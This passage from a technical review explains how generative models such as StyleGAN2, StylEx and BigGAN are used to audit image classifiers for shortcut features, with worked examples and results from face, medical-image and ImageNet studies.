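where μ is the mean of these distances over the example faces and σ is their standard deviation. A channel ranks high if it shifts by a similar amount in every example. Shen and colleagues had needed about 10,000 faces with an attribute and 10,000 without it, while this method usually needed 10 to 30 faces with it. In tests on sideburns, smiling and gray hair, 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, if the search covered only channels that act on the right part of the face.

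Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and inspected the top 30 channels for each attribute by eye. They found single channels that controlled 16 of the attributes, including glasses, smiling, lipstick, gray hair and earrings, although they noted that the earrings channel also affects gender. They found no clean control for the other ten, which tended to be correlated with other attributes in the training photos. For example, high cheekbones go with smiling, which is consistent with the smile audit, where the cheekbone edit changed the mouth.

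Apparent age was also among the ten. Separate channels controlled wrinkles, gray hair and glasses, but no single channel made a face older. A tester of a glasses classifier could adjust the wrinkle and gray-hair channels together without touching the glasses channel. This would avoid the most damaging side effect, a change to the glasses themselves, but would miss other signs of age.

This search succeeded for 16 attributes, but StyleGAN2 may have single-channel controls for others. A different search found clean channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, two of the ten attributes for which this one failed. In that search, Wu and colleagues computed which pixels respond to each channel and compared them with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. They called a channel locally active if it mostly affected the same region across 1,000 pictures.

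In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (30.9%) were locally active. The share was 15.3% in a model of cars and 7.8% in a model of bedrooms. A channel that isn't locally active may still control something meaningful across several regions, and not every locally active channel controls something a person would recognise. Still, the drop from faces to bedrooms is a reason not to assume that a method tested on portraits will work as well on other scenes.

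Editing a real photograph is harder because the tester must first find latent numbers that reproduce it, a step called inversion. Wu and colleagues got the most accurate copies by adjusting all 9,088 style values in S, which can fit more detail than the 512 numbers in W. But edits to those copies looked the least natural, since the fitted values could lie far from any that the generator normally uses. Inversion in W gave the least accurate copies and the most natural edits. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder network to guess the style values, then adjusted its guess for only 50 steps, where full optimisation takes a few thousand. This trade-off matters to a tester because an inaccurate copy may lack the detail the classifier relies on, while an unnatural edit may change the classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

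### Why unlabelled pictures cannot settle the matter

StyleGAN2 is not trained to give each attribute its own channel, so the separation is a by-product of its design. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a separation from unlabelled data without suitable assumptions about the model and the data.

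A rotation shows why. Let z₁ stand for apparent age and z₂ for how prominent a person's glasses are, and suppose both are independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The variances of u₁ and u₂ are both (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They are therefore also independent normal numbers with variance 1. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂ as its input, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the same faces.

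The two generators produce the same pictures equally often, so you could not tell which one has the "right" inputs even from infinitely many unlabelled pictures. In the first generator each number controls one attribute, while in the second a step of 1 in u₁ raises both age and glasses by about 0.71. The theorem generalizes this example. Any two or more independent latent variables with a density, normally distributed or not, can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but keep the distribution the same.

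The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out disentanglement on real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution. StyleGAN2's style channels may be a partial example, since its design ties each channel to one feature map.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often such luck can be expected. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, using six methods and seven datasets of simple pictures. The random seed and training settings seemed to affect how well a model separated the attributes more than the method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the successful models without labels. A tester who trains several generators would have a similar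 problem choosing one, although the autoencoders were much simpler than StyleGAN2.

### Correlated attributes share dimensions

The rotation example assumed that age and glasses are independent, which is rarely true in a collection of photographs. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them on pictures of simple objects in which two attributes were correlated. In one dataset, these were object size and viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used two latent dimensions that each encoded both attributes. One dimension changed size and angle together along the main trend, and the other captured small deviations from it.

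Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to separate two attributes by their latent dimensions. When size and angle were most strongly correlated, they scored 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. Their score fell to 0.13 with a weaker correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was smaller in two other image datasets, where the strongly correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20 against medians of 0.13 and 0.16.

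The usual disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem because they average over all attributes. Out of 180 models trained on the strongly correlated pictures, even the best-scoring one mixed size and angle in the same two dimensions. A tester should therefore check the pair of attributes in question.

They also proved that when attributes are correlated, a generator that separates them fits the data worse. If a generator's inputs are independent, giving age and glasses one input each makes the two attributes independent in its pictures. In the invented collection of 1,000 photos, half of the people wear glasses and half look older than fifty, so 25% of this generator's pictures would show a younger person with glasses. The real share is 1%, and the generator has to mix the attributes to match the photos exactly.

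The proof assumes independent latent numbers, which StyleGAN2 has in Z but not in W or S. Karras, Laine and Aila added w to avoid that restriction. StyleGAN2 can therefore keep two correlated attributes separate in W or S and still match the photos, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

### When the generator inherits the correlation

Training the generator on the same photos as the classifier is a convenient way to make test faces resemble the classifier's training data. However, a correlation in those photos that led the classifier to learn a shortcut can also entangle the correlated features in the generator's latent space. The problem is worst for strong correlations, which are also the most likely to produce a shortcut.

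Suppose that of the two invented classifiers from earlier, A, which relies on frames, has the logit 4z₂, and B, which relies on apparent age, has the logit 4z₁. Suppose also that the generator has learned the mixed inputs u₁ and u₂. A step of 1 in u₁ raises both logits by 2.8, so the two classifiers look identical. A step in u₂ would separate them, because it makes a face younger while adding glasses, which raises A's logit and lowers B's. But u₂ corresponds to the dimension that covered only small deviations from the main trend in the experiments by Träuble and colleagues, so the generator could produce few such faces.

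*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) measured this distortion with a program that draws coloured shapes. In one version, the drawing style also changed the object's size, making rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. The audit measured each attribute's influence with an F-statistic, which compares the variation linked to that attribute with the leftover variation. With the clean program, size had the most influence at 11.4, and style scored 2.4. With the entangled one, size fell to 3.6 and style rose to 7.1, so a tester who did not know about the flaw would have blamed style instead of size.

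Newer image tools still have trouble changing one feature without changing others. According to *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), changing gender realistically in CelebA photos often requires changing the hairstyle too, so edited pairs rarely differ in gender alone.

### Labels, matched pairs and broader photos

A few labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures, less than 0.02% of the collection, to fit a linear correction for the two dimensions in which trained models had mixed size and angle. The correction lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for a weaker one. With 10,000 labels, the first score fell only slightly further, to 0.15. The correction also failed in some cases, for instance when an attribute such as colour had no natural order.

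Weak supervision worked better. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, without labelling which one. These models often separated the attributes perfectly, even when they were strongly correlated. Neighbouring video frames can supply such pairs because little changes between them, but they cannot show the same person with a different gender or skin colour. Träuble and colleagues acknowledged that it may be impossible to change a sensitive attribute by itself. For these attributes, the tester would already need the pairs that the generator is supposed to produce.

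The tester can also train the generator on a broader collection in which the two attributes vary more freely. This requires knowing which correlation to remove, and the new faces may differ from the classifier's usual inputs in other ways. One model trained only on pictures in which size and angle were correlated could still reconstruct combinations absent from its training data. This suggests that a generator with mixed latent dimensions may still be able to draw the rare combinations, as long as the tester can find the right latent values.

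A tester who cannot retrain can still correct the edit, as Shen and colleagues did by projection. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) corrects edits to facial muscle movements by accounting for correlated movements while fitting each direction, then projecting out other unwanted attributes.

### Newer results on what a generator can learn

Research since 2025 has specified more exactly which assumptions make the true attributes recoverable. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved that a model can recover them without labels, even if they are correlated, under two main conditions. Small changes in different attributes must alter the image in perpendicular directions, and every combination of attribute values must be possible. The recovered attributes may still be in a different order or on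 a different scale.

The first condition can detect the rotation. Let a be the change in the pixels for a small step in age and b the change for a small step in glasses, with a and b perpendicular. The changes for u₁ and u₂ are then (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, and their dot product is (|b|² − |a|²)/2. This is zero only if age and glasses change the picture by equal amounts, so the mixed directions are usually not perpendicular and the condition can rule them out.

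Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine attributes. Without the perpendicularity condition, the models consistently failed to recover the attributes, but with it many came close to perfect recovery, whether or not the attributes were correlated. Real faces are harder because age and glasses may not affect the pixels in perpendicular directions. The second condition also fails if two features always coincide, as they would if every older person in the photos wore glasses and no younger person did.

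StyleGAN2's training already includes a related penalty, which Karras and colleagues added so that equal steps in W would change the picture by equal amounts. The penalty is lowest when different directions in W have perpendicular effects of equal size. But when the effects are equal in size, the rotated directions also have perpendicular effects, so this penalty cannot by itself single out the direction for age.

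Diffusion models also need extra assumptions. In *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025) proved that diffusion models can separate a picture's content from its style if the style is observed and independent of the content. Photos in which style and content are correlated violate the second requirement. Wang and colleagues also found that an edited collection can look right as a whole even though individual pictures have lost their original content. In a classifier test, edited pictures could therefore stop matching their labels without the overall statistics showing it. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the underlying variables from an already trained diffusion model, using the order of events in time or other side information.

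Agreement between several generators would not settle the question either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes learning the same representation in every training run from learning one that matches the true attributes. If every generator learns from photos in which older people wear glasses more often, all of them could mix glasses and age in the same way.

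It is unclear what it would mean to separate some pairs of attributes cleanly. *Omni-Attribute* (2025), a system for transferring chosen attributes between images, mostly kept Vincent van Gogh's hairstyle when the task was to transfer only his identity. Its developers suggested giving more weight to training data with varied hairstyles, but left open whether hairstyle is part of a person's identity.

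## Training the generator to show what the classifier uses, 2021 to 2025

Editing a disentangled latent space cannot reveal that a classifier relies on an attribute if the generator never draws that attribute. An ordinary GAN learns to produce images that resemble its training photos, and its training does not involve the classifier being tested. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of retinal photographs, where a generator may leave out signs of disease that a classifier relies on. The paper's method, StylEx, addresses this by using the classifier when training the generator.

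### How StylEx uses the classifier

StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 generator G together with a discriminator and an encoder E, while the tested classifier C stays fixed. For each training photo x, the encoder computes a latent vector E(x) and the classifier computes class probabilities C(x). The generator computes its style values from these two vectors, joined into one, and outputs a reconstruction of the photo, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).

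The encoder lets a tester edit real photos as well as generated ones. It also means that every generated picture has an original to compare it with. Training adjusts the generator and encoder to reduce the sum of four terms:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

- L_adv is the usual GAN term, which is low when the discriminator takes the copy for a real photo.
- L_reg is StyleGAN2's own penalty on uneven latent steps.
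- L_rec measures how far the copy is from the original. It adds up the pixel differences, a perceptual distance called LPIPS (which compares the two pictures' activations inside an image network) and the difference between the latent vectors E(x′) and E(x).
- L_cls measures how far the classifier's output on the copy is from its output on the original.

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the classifier gives class k the probability pₖ for the original and p′ₖ for the copy, then

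L_cls = Σₖ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ / pₖ).

Suppose a classifier gives a retinal photo a 90% probability of disease. L_cls is about 0.01 if the copy gets 85%, but about 1.76 if the copy looks healthy and gets 10%. Leaving out a lesion would add little to the pixel difference between the photo and the copy, since a lesion of 100 pixels covers only 0.04% of a photo 512 pixels square.

### Searching for the channels that matter

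After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for style channels that affect the classifier. It starts with a set of images that the classifier does not assign to a class y, and searches for edits that raise the logit for y:

1. For each image, move every channel up and down, one at a time, and record how much the logit for y changes.
2. Average the changes over the images. Discard any channel that raises the average in both directions.
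3. Select the channel and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images whose logit this edit raised by more than a threshold t.
5. Repeat with the remaining images and channels until no images are left or the list has M channels.

In an invented example, a classifier classifies four faces as young, and AttFind searches for edits that raise the logit for "old". The threshold is 2, and the list may have two channels. The table gives the change in the logit for each edit, and moving any channel the other way lowers the logit.

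| Edit | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 up (adds glasses) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Channel 2 up (deepens wrinkles) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Channel 3 down (turns hair gray) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

AttFind first selects channel 1 and removes faces 1 and 2, whose scores both rose by more than 2. On the two remaining faces, channel 2 averages 0 and channel 3 averages 1.4, so AttFind selects channel 3 and stops.

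AttFind leaves wrinkles off the list, although they moved two faces past the threshold, because glasses had already accounted for both. It therefore produces a short list of edits that together affect many images, but the list may omit some influential features. A tester who wants all the influential features can skip the step that removes images.

The same channels can also explain the classifier's answer for one photo. StylEx can rank them by their effect on that photo alone, or combine edits to them one by one until the answer changes. In one of the paper's examples, three edits to a picture of a leaf each had a small effect on the probability, but together they changed the classifier's answer.

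### The retinal classifier and other results

The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. They edited up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 random images and counted how many images changed class. They compared the results with two baselines that used an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. For the first, they ran AttFind on this generator. For the second, they used the channel search by Wu and colleagues, which picks channels whose values differ most between the classes.

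| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, Wu and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On faces, almost all of the improvement came from the search method, AttFind, which tests each edit on the classifier. The older search relies on statistics from unedited images. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point.

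Training the generator to show what the classifier uses mattered much more for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small, local details. The ordinary generator produced only eyes that the classifier called healthy, and none of its edits produced a diseased one. A tester with only this generator might have concluded that the classifier depended on no visible feature of the retina. One precaution is to run the classifier on unedited generated pictures first. If nearly all of them fall into one class, the generator is probably missing something that the classifier uses.

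The figure for cats and dogs is low for another reason: the two animals differ in so many ways that ten edits are rarely enough. With 40 edits, the share rose to 94%.

### Does the generator show only the classifier's view?

StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output, C(x), so its edits may reflect what the classifier has learned about a class more than how real pictures vary. Every style value depends partly on C(x), so in principle one channel could encode the classifier's score. Changing that channel might then change everything that usually accompanies a high score, including features the classifier ignores. The generator could also lower L_cls by adding faint patterns that affect the classifier but that people cannot see, as in an adversarial example.

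The face results are some evidence against this, because the ordinary generator produced nearly the same figures without ever receiving the classifier's output. The retinal result has no such comparison, but the top features StylEx found for the retinal and leaf classifiers matched known signs of disease.

A user study tested whether people could recognise the edits. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then had to pick the same attribute from two further animations, so guessing would be right half the time. For perceived gender, they were right 96% of the time with StylEx and 78.3% with the channels from Wu and colleagues' search. The figures were 98.3% and 85% for perceived age, 93.3% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% and 91% for leaves.

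A second group described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx channels, all the descriptions had a word in common. Everyone used "glasses" to describe the top channel of the perceived-age classifier, so this classifier appears to have relied on glasses, a spurious feature for judging age.

These answers make invisible patterns an unlikely explanation for most of the edits, but each edit may still have changed more than one attribute. If a channel always added glasses and wrinkles together, people could still recognise it and might mention only the glasses. The study had no equivalent of the human labels that Balakrishnan and colleagues used to measure side effects.

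*Explaining in Style* also cautions that the edits explain the classifier, not the true label. If adding a brown spot to a leaf image changes the answer from "healthy" to "sick", the classifier responds to brown spots, but a real leaf with one is not necessarily sick.

### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

This caution is especially important in medicine, where doctors might mistake patterns a classifier relies on for facts about a disease. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight tasks. These were predicting smoking, high blood pressure and sex from photographs of the retina; cataracts, poor blood sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye; and abnormalities and the patient's race from chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then interpreted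 the edits.

Some of the edits showed features that doctors already use. The cataract classifier responded to spokes in the lens, and the X-ray classifier to an enlarged left side of the heart. Other edits pointed to probable shortcuts:

- Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.
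- Darker chest X-rays raised the predicted probability of an abnormality. The panel suspected portable machines, which vary more in exposure and which hospitals often use for sicker patients at the bedside. (The paper's abstract calls these images underexposed, but its results and tables describe them as overexposed.)
- A thicker corneal arcus, a ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. Doctors on the panel had expected the opposite.

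The researchers traced the last result to how the photos had been collected, which they could not have learned from the edited images alone. The photos came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier.

In one retinal edit, making the blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible raised the predicted probability that a patient was male, while previous studies suggested the reverse. The panel thought that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in the dataset might be responsible. Lang and colleagues treated all such explanations as hypotheses because they had not designed the method to establish what causes a disease.

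How the researchers selected attributes also limits what the lists can show. Of 5,952 style channels, they excluded the first 2,048 because these often made coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining channel up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, producing about 7.8 million edited images per classifier. For each channel, they counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15, then adjusted the required share of images by hand until about ten attributes remained. The number of attributes on a list therefore does not measure how many features the classifier uses and cannot be used to compare two classifiers.

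An expert in each field then chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by how clear and plausible they looked. This selection favours features that people already understand. Even so, the experts could see some edits that they could not explain.

The classifiers' AUC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, ranged from 0.70 for blood sugar and 0.71 for smoking to 0.97 for abnormal X-rays. The features found for the weaker classifiers are less informative about the medical condition, though they still describe what those classifiers respond to.

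### Five skin-lesion classifiers compared

StyleGAN works well on standardised images such as X-rays, but Lang and colleagues warned that it can perform poorly on skin photographs, which vary in background, lighting and angle. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different kind of GAN to audit five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

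Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm were academic systems, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. The classifiers had to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. The audit used ordinary photos and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

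The generator takes a photo and a target range for the classifier's probability, for example 0.9 to 1. It is trained to make pictures that look real, bring the classifier's output close to the target, and allow the generator to recover the original photo from them. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and used them to make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photo. Comparing the two versions with each other rather than with the original guards against mistaking changes that the generator makes to every picture for features the classifier uses.

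They also corrected a flaw related to the objection to StylEx. In the original method, the discriminator compared generated pictures with real photos that had received the target score. This encouraged the generator to copy anything common in those photos, whether or not the classifier used it. In the new version, the discriminator compared generated pictures with real photos across all scores.

Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They noted which picture looked more likely to show a melanoma and listed every feature that differed. To make the classifiers comparable, the researchers used the same 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photos for all five.

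| Feature | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards "malignant" in all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards "malignant" in all five |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards "malignant" in all five on ordinary photos, most prominently in SIIM-ISIC |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards "malignant" in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images |
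| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Most prominent in SIIM-ISIC |
| More pronounced skin grooves | Towards "benign" in Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Pinker image | Towards "benign" in DeepDerm and "malignant" in Scanoma |

The classifiers responded in mostly similar ways to the lesion's own colour, which dermatologists also use, and differed more in their responses to the surrounding skin and the lighting. ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions occurred on dermoscopic images, a type it had not been trained on.

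Hair was usually associated with a "benign" prediction in dermoscopic images but could be associated with a "malignant" one in ordinary photos. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), study co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggested that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the association with "malignant" but not the one with "benign".

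Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanomas.

### Checking the audit without a generator

Each pair could differ in several features at once, so a feature that the dermatologists often noted was not necessarily the one that changed the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues could test only colour separately, because ordinary software can shift a picture's colour without changing anything else. When they shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images, the classifiers' outputs changed in the directions the audit had found. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

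This is good evidence for the colour result, and it makes the rest of the audit more credible. But no comparable tool could add or remove a pigment network alone, so most of the other features were not confirmed in this way. The researchers also retrained some of the generators and found that the same features varied again, which rules out one source of chance but not a bias that all the generators share.

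The audit cannot show whether the effect of darker surrounding skin on the classifiers came from skin tone or lighting, because the generators could have mixed the two. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin tones less accurately. The SIIM-ISIC classifier, which showed the effect most, was trained only on images of light skin.

How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also a poor measure of how strongly a classifier depends on it, because the count depends on how many photos the feature is relevant to, what the generator tends to change and what a dermatologist can see. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes several of the findings more cautiously than the earlier paper does, writing, for example, that the edited images "suggested" a dependence.

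### Generators trained without the classifier

Training a new generator for every classifier takes a lot of computing time. Training StylEx took eight days on four of Google's specialised AI chips for each medical model, and each skin-lesion generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. Other researchers have kept the generator independent of the classifier, which also avoids the objection that the generator has access to the classifier's output.

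Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, trained a small network to find the latent edit for a chosen attribute in an existing generator. They gave each attribute two scores. Necessity is the share of positively classified images with the attribute that become negative when the edit removes it. Sufficiency is the share of negatively classified images without the attribute that become positive when the edit adds it. For example, if a classifier classifies 200 faces with lipstick as attractive, and removing the lipstick changes the result for 50 of them, the necessity of lipstick is 0.25. The edits also changed attributes that tend to accompany the chosen one, which the researchers considered more realistic. The scores can therefore include the effects of those attributes.

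In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead restricted the edits to latent directions with a specific meaning, such as changing the shape of a face without changing its colour. They found these directions using tools that locate the parts of a face, then moved in whichever one most raised the classifier's score.

A simpler method came from Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*. They trained StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, on CelebA without any input from the classifier. To explain an answer, they find a latent vector z that reproduces the photo and repeatedly apply the update

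z ← z + η∇f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's predicted probability, ∇ is its gradient with respect to z, and η sets the step size. Each step moves z in the direction that raises the probability fastest, and the process stops when the probability reaches a target. An adversarial attack does the same with pixels, but here every intermediate picture comes from the generator, so the changes tend to be visible and realistic.

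The update changes many attributes at once. To measure these changes, Goldwasser and Hooker fitted a logistic regression to predict each of a set of CelebA attributes from the latent vectors of 10,000 photos. An attribute's score is its predicted probability after the edit minus its probability before. When they averaged the scores over 100 faces for each classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the features that most distinguished "young", "attractive" and "female" faces.

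These scores measure what changed in the picture, which may differ from what changed the classifier's answer. The invented classifier A from earlier, with the logit 4z₂, depends only on glasses (z₂) and not on age (z₁). Suppose age and glasses have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photos, and the generator has two independent inputs v₁ and v₂, each with variance 1. It matches the photos if

z₁ = (√1.8 v₁ − √0.2 v₂)/√2 and z₂ = (√1.8 v₁ + √0.2 v₂)/√2.

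The gradient of A's logit is proportional to (√1.8, √0.2). A step equal to this vector raises z₂ (glasses) by (1.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 1.41 and z₁ (age) by (1.8 − 0.2)/√2 = 1.13. The edit ages the face almost as much as it adds glasses, so age would get a high score although A ignores it. If the correlation were 0, the edit would leave age unchanged, even though both inputs would still affect both attributes. The method therefore handles mixed latent dimensions but not correlated attributes. An edit that changes only age would reveal the error, because A's logit would stay the same.

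The scores also cover only attributes that have a label. In one example, the edit for the gender classifier removed a person's hair below the ears, but the scores did not reflect this change because CelebA has no label for hair length. Some photos also had no close match in the latent space, so the generator altered the profile, eyes or hair before any edit began.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on faces and handwritten digits. Training the generator with the classifier had barely improved StylEx's results on faces, so faces are an easy case for a generator trained independently of the classifier. If a generator can generate only images of healthy retinas, following the classifier's gradient through it will not produce an image of a diseased one.

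## Searching latent space for misclassified images, 2020 to 2026

Software engineers have also used generators to test classifiers, mainly to find pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Their searches usually change many attributes at once, so they find failures quickly but do little to explain them. The search may also change what the picture shows, so it can be unclear whether the classifier made a mistake.

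### Supplying the correct answer

A software test needs an input and the expected output. For a new image, nobody knows the right output until a person labels it, which testers call the oracle problem. To get around this, testers usually start with a labelled image, called the seed, and change it so little that the label should stay the same. If the classifier's answer changes, they count a failure.

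Most of these methods limit how much the pixels may change. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) objected in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that this limit also restricts which faults a tester can find. For example, a strict pixel limit rules out testing a classifier on a picture in which a dog has moved across a lawn, because many pixels change even though the picture still shows a dog on a lawn.

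The researchers used a conditional generator, which takes a class label as well as a random vector. If the generator works properly, the correct label for a picture generated from "palace" is already known. They then changed the picture by adjusting values inside the generator, where small changes can move an object or alter its shape.

### Changes to several generator layers

The generator was BigGAN, a GAN that draws the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each of its layers passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. An ordinary latent edit changes only the vector that enters the first layer, but Dunn and colleagues changed the activations at several layers. If layer i normally turns its input a into gᵢ(a), the edited layer outputs

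gᵢ(a) + pᵢ,

where pᵢ contains one adjustment for each activation. As in StyleGAN, early layers mostly control shapes and later ones colours and textures. The 2021 experiments changed only the first six of 18 layers, because people can recognise those features more easily.

The search starts with every adjustment at zero and a chosen wrong answer, such as "castle" for a palace. It then changes the adjustments step by step to reduce

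L = (highest score of any other class) − (score of the chosen class) + c,

where c is a safety margin. The search succeeds when L falls below zero. Suppose c is 0.1 and the classifier gives the seed 0.7 for "palace" and 0.2 for "castle". L is then 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the edited picture gets 0.3 for "palace" and 0.6 for "castle", L is −0.2 and the search stops.

To keep the label intact, the method limits the total size of the adjustments, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version that set this limit at 1 and raised it slightly after every step, so that the search would tend to find small changes first.

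Limiting the size of an edit does not guarantee that a palace still looks like a palace. In the 2020 study, five people judged each picture before and after the edit, and the majority judgement was used. The 2021 paper cites those judgements and puts the share of tests that keep their label at about 80%. But the 2020 study reports over 80% only for changes spread across all the layers. Changes to only the first six layers alter shapes more than textures, so they may preserve the label less often.

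### Eight planted faults

Dunn and colleagues then checked whether their tests could reveal a known dependence. They trained eight classifiers on a few hundred pictures each, chosen and sometimes mislabelled so that an irrelevant feature predicted the class. One classifier was trained on pictures of palaces and castles, all labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They confirmed that each classifier had learned to rely on the irrelevant feature by testing it on two small sets of further pictures, one with the same pattern and one with the reverse.

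They generated 200 tests per classifier, half in each direction, and inspected every pair of pictures to count how often the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the way expected from the fault. For instance, if the classifier now called a palace a castle, the sky should be cloudier.

| Planted rule | Fault visible, first class to second | Fault visible, second class to first |
|---|---|---|
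| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
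| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

They offered two explanations for the low figures. A classifier may have learned some other feature that happened to accompany the planted one, or the generator may be bad at making the required change. The results for oranges and lemons fit the second explanation. The search often removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added them to lemons, so a tester who saw only the lemons could have missed the fault. This was probably because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves.

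The high figures are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Turning an alp into a volcano might weaken the colours even if the classifier ignores colour, since volcanoes may look greyer in the generator's training photos. Dunn and colleagues ran the same pairs of classes through an ordinary classifier but did not report the matching percentages. They also did the counting themselves, knowing which fault to look for, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Later researchers have planted dependencies in classifiers to score AI agents that search for them.

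### Failures that suggest no simple rule

The ordinary classifier was EfficientNet-B4, from the most accurate family of ImageNet models at the time. The search produced at least 200 failures for every pair of classes, but the images suggested no rule as simple as "cloudy means castle". Dunn and colleagues argue that this is expected because networks mostly use features that no person would name. A network does not need the concept of a leg to tell lions from sunflowers. Fur is more reliable, since a lion's legs may be hidden, and some numerical property of the pixels may be more reliable still.

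The argument is plausible, but these failures are weak evidence for it. Each test changed activations across six layers, so a classifier that relied on three ordinary features could also produce pairs with no obvious pattern. In the StylEx user study, where each edit changed a single channel, people usually agreed on a word for the change. That study covered only the top channels of a few classifiers, so it isn't conclusive either.

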